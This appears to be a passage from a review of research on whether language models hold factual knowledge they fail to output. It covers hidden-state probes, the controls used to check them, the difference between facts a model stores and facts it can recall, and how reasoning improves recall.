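K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, and internal scores can also use its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher K than every external score.

One example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma 2's scores for three of the six candidate answers.

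| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

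The probe ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs, although the model would write "BMW" about three times in four.

The study tested chat versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model judged them. For the 64 per cent of questions where the samples did not include the dataset's own answer, the researchers added it.

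In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe gave a higher K than the best external score, with an average relative gap of 40 per cent. If the best external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a gap of that size would put the probe at 70 per cent. The gap was 57 per cent in Gemma and 14 per cent in Llama. Llama's gap was small because Llama was good at judging answers shown to it, so asking a model to check an answer can recover part of what it fails to write.

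For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples gave an accuracy of only 23.7 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent from taking the model's most probable next token at each step. If the samples had always included the correct answer, accuracy would have been 32.0 per cent.

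### Does the probe read the answer or learn it?

A probe trained on facts might add knowledge that the model lacks, as OptiPrompt's trained vectors did when they extracted correct answers from a network with random weights. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training data, and for marriages they also kept anyone in one set from appearing as the spouse in the other. They chose relations with too many possible answers for guessing to work well. Their measure K compares answers to the same question, so recognizing easy questions does not raise a probe's score. They also trained mainly on questions that the model answered correctly, pairing the right answer with a wrong one from the same model, because otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows an answer instead of whether the answer is right.

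These steps make it unlikely that the probe memorized the facts, but it could still have used cues in the text of the answers. The correct answers in training matched the dataset's wording exactly, and the wrong ones came from sampling with extra randomness, so the probe may partly have learned what a well-formed name looks like. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that when models write their own answers, ten features of the visible text can predict correctness at least as well as a probe. *Inside-Out* reports no such baseline.

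Villuri and colleagues also argue that much "hidden" knowledge is already in the output. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from given premises. Half the conclusions did, but the model always answered yes. A probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96 per cent of comparisons, and the model's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no" did so in 89 per cent. This difference was always positive. Raising the cut-off above zero, to a value chosen without using the type of argument under test, increased accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe outperformed the logits by less than one point.

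A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding a constant to every score does not change their ranking. The experiment also concerned logic rather than recall, but it shows why a probe should be compared with the model's logits as well as its final answers.

Another control trains the probe on a different model's hidden states. If Llama's states predict Gemma's successes as well as Gemma's own do, the probe is measuring something about the question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using hidden states from the question alone. On factual questions, another model's states worked about as well as a model's own in two of the three models. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the questions. On the rest, a model's own states had an advantage of about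 5 per cent, which was significant for every pair of models on all three factual datasets. There was no advantage for mathematics. The states therefore contain something specific to a model's own memory for facts, but much of a probe's accuracy in predicting success comes from how hard the question is.

A probe might learn from its labels instead of reading what the model holds, so the number of labels it needs matters. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) fitted a linear model to hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples, and the linear model often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. Those examples could teach the typical size of a figure, but that makes it harder to explain why the method also beat the written answers after training only on other statistics. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025)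 describes two probes on the same model, one for the correct option and one for the option the model would choose. The first was right more often than the model, and the two probes disagreed, so the hidden states held both a choice and some evidence against it.

The probe in *Inside-Out* reads the model's hidden state after the model has processed both the question and a candidate answer, so even a perfect probe would not show that the model can get from the question to the answer. If the question asks who a person married, and the training text always named the spouse first, the model might recognize the spouse's name when shown it but be unable to produce it from the person's name, as the reversal curse would predict. The weights would then hold the fact only in the direction from spouse to person.

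### Empty shelves or lost keys

Hidden states are available only for open models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used only models' answers to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot retrieve. The researchers built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, sampling eight responses to each question.

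A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it in the setting where it probably learned it. The model receives the Wikipedia text up to the missing name, typically about 100 words. In one task it continues the passage, and in the other it answers a question about it. More than half of the gradable responses must be right on at least one task. A fact counts as known if the model passes all four questions without the passage, two in the direction of the text and two in reverse. The researchers tested for knowledge with and without "thinking", in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers.

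The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11 to 12 per cent with thinking. Model size mainly affected encoding. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion, while a growing share of the errors came from failed recall.

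Rare facts were the clearest case. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results, in per cent, on facts from the most visited and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Popular pages | Rarely visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Recalled without thinking, of those encoded | 84.6 | 63.3 |
| Recalled with thinking, of those encoded | 95.9 | 83.4 |

The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two encoding tasks but as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would meet the first standard 99 per cent of the time and the second only 66 per cent of the time. About a third of the facts would be classed as stored but not recalled, even though every test was equally hard. Answers about the same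 fact are not independent, so the real distortion is smaller, but it also exaggerates the difference between popular and rare facts. Completing a passage may also show memory for a string of words more than for a fact, a distinction Niu and colleagues had drawn in their critique of knowledge neurons.

The effect of thinking is better evidence that models fail to recall facts they have encoded. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they could not recall without it, but only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that were not encoded. If thinking merely produced lucky guesses, the two groups should have differed less.

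Calderon and colleagues conclude that models showing the reversal curse hold the association in both directions and fail only to retrieve it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse, but reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. The multiple-choice result does not establish their conclusion, because the options include the missing name. A model asked which band first played at a certain club can recall where each listed band first played, which needs only the forward association.

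### Why thinking helps with a one-step fact

Recalling where a band first played takes no chain of reasoning, so it is not obvious why writing before answering would help a model. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. It estimated the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, for k up to 100. Reasoning raised this chance at every k, and in some cases nearly doubled it. If reasoning had only made already likely answers more likely, its advantage should have shrunk as k grew.

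They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy on the harder dataset from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the model evidently uses the extra computation. Very long filler made results worse, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

The rest came from the content of the reasoning. The researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with reasoning off. This worked better than meaningless text of similar length. Without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it named the right king once the prompt listed the others. Recalled facts can also mislead the model. On the harder dataset, 41.4 per cent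 of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more false facts, which explains part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained between answers to the same question.

Training can improve recall even when models answer without written reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding models for correct direct answers raised accuracy by about 27 per cent in relative terms, averaged over three model families and three sets of questions. The untrained models could usually produce the same facts within 256 samples, so the training mostly made rare answers common. It would work less well for the answers in *Inside-Out* that never appeared in 1,000 attempts, because it can only reward correct answers that the model produces.
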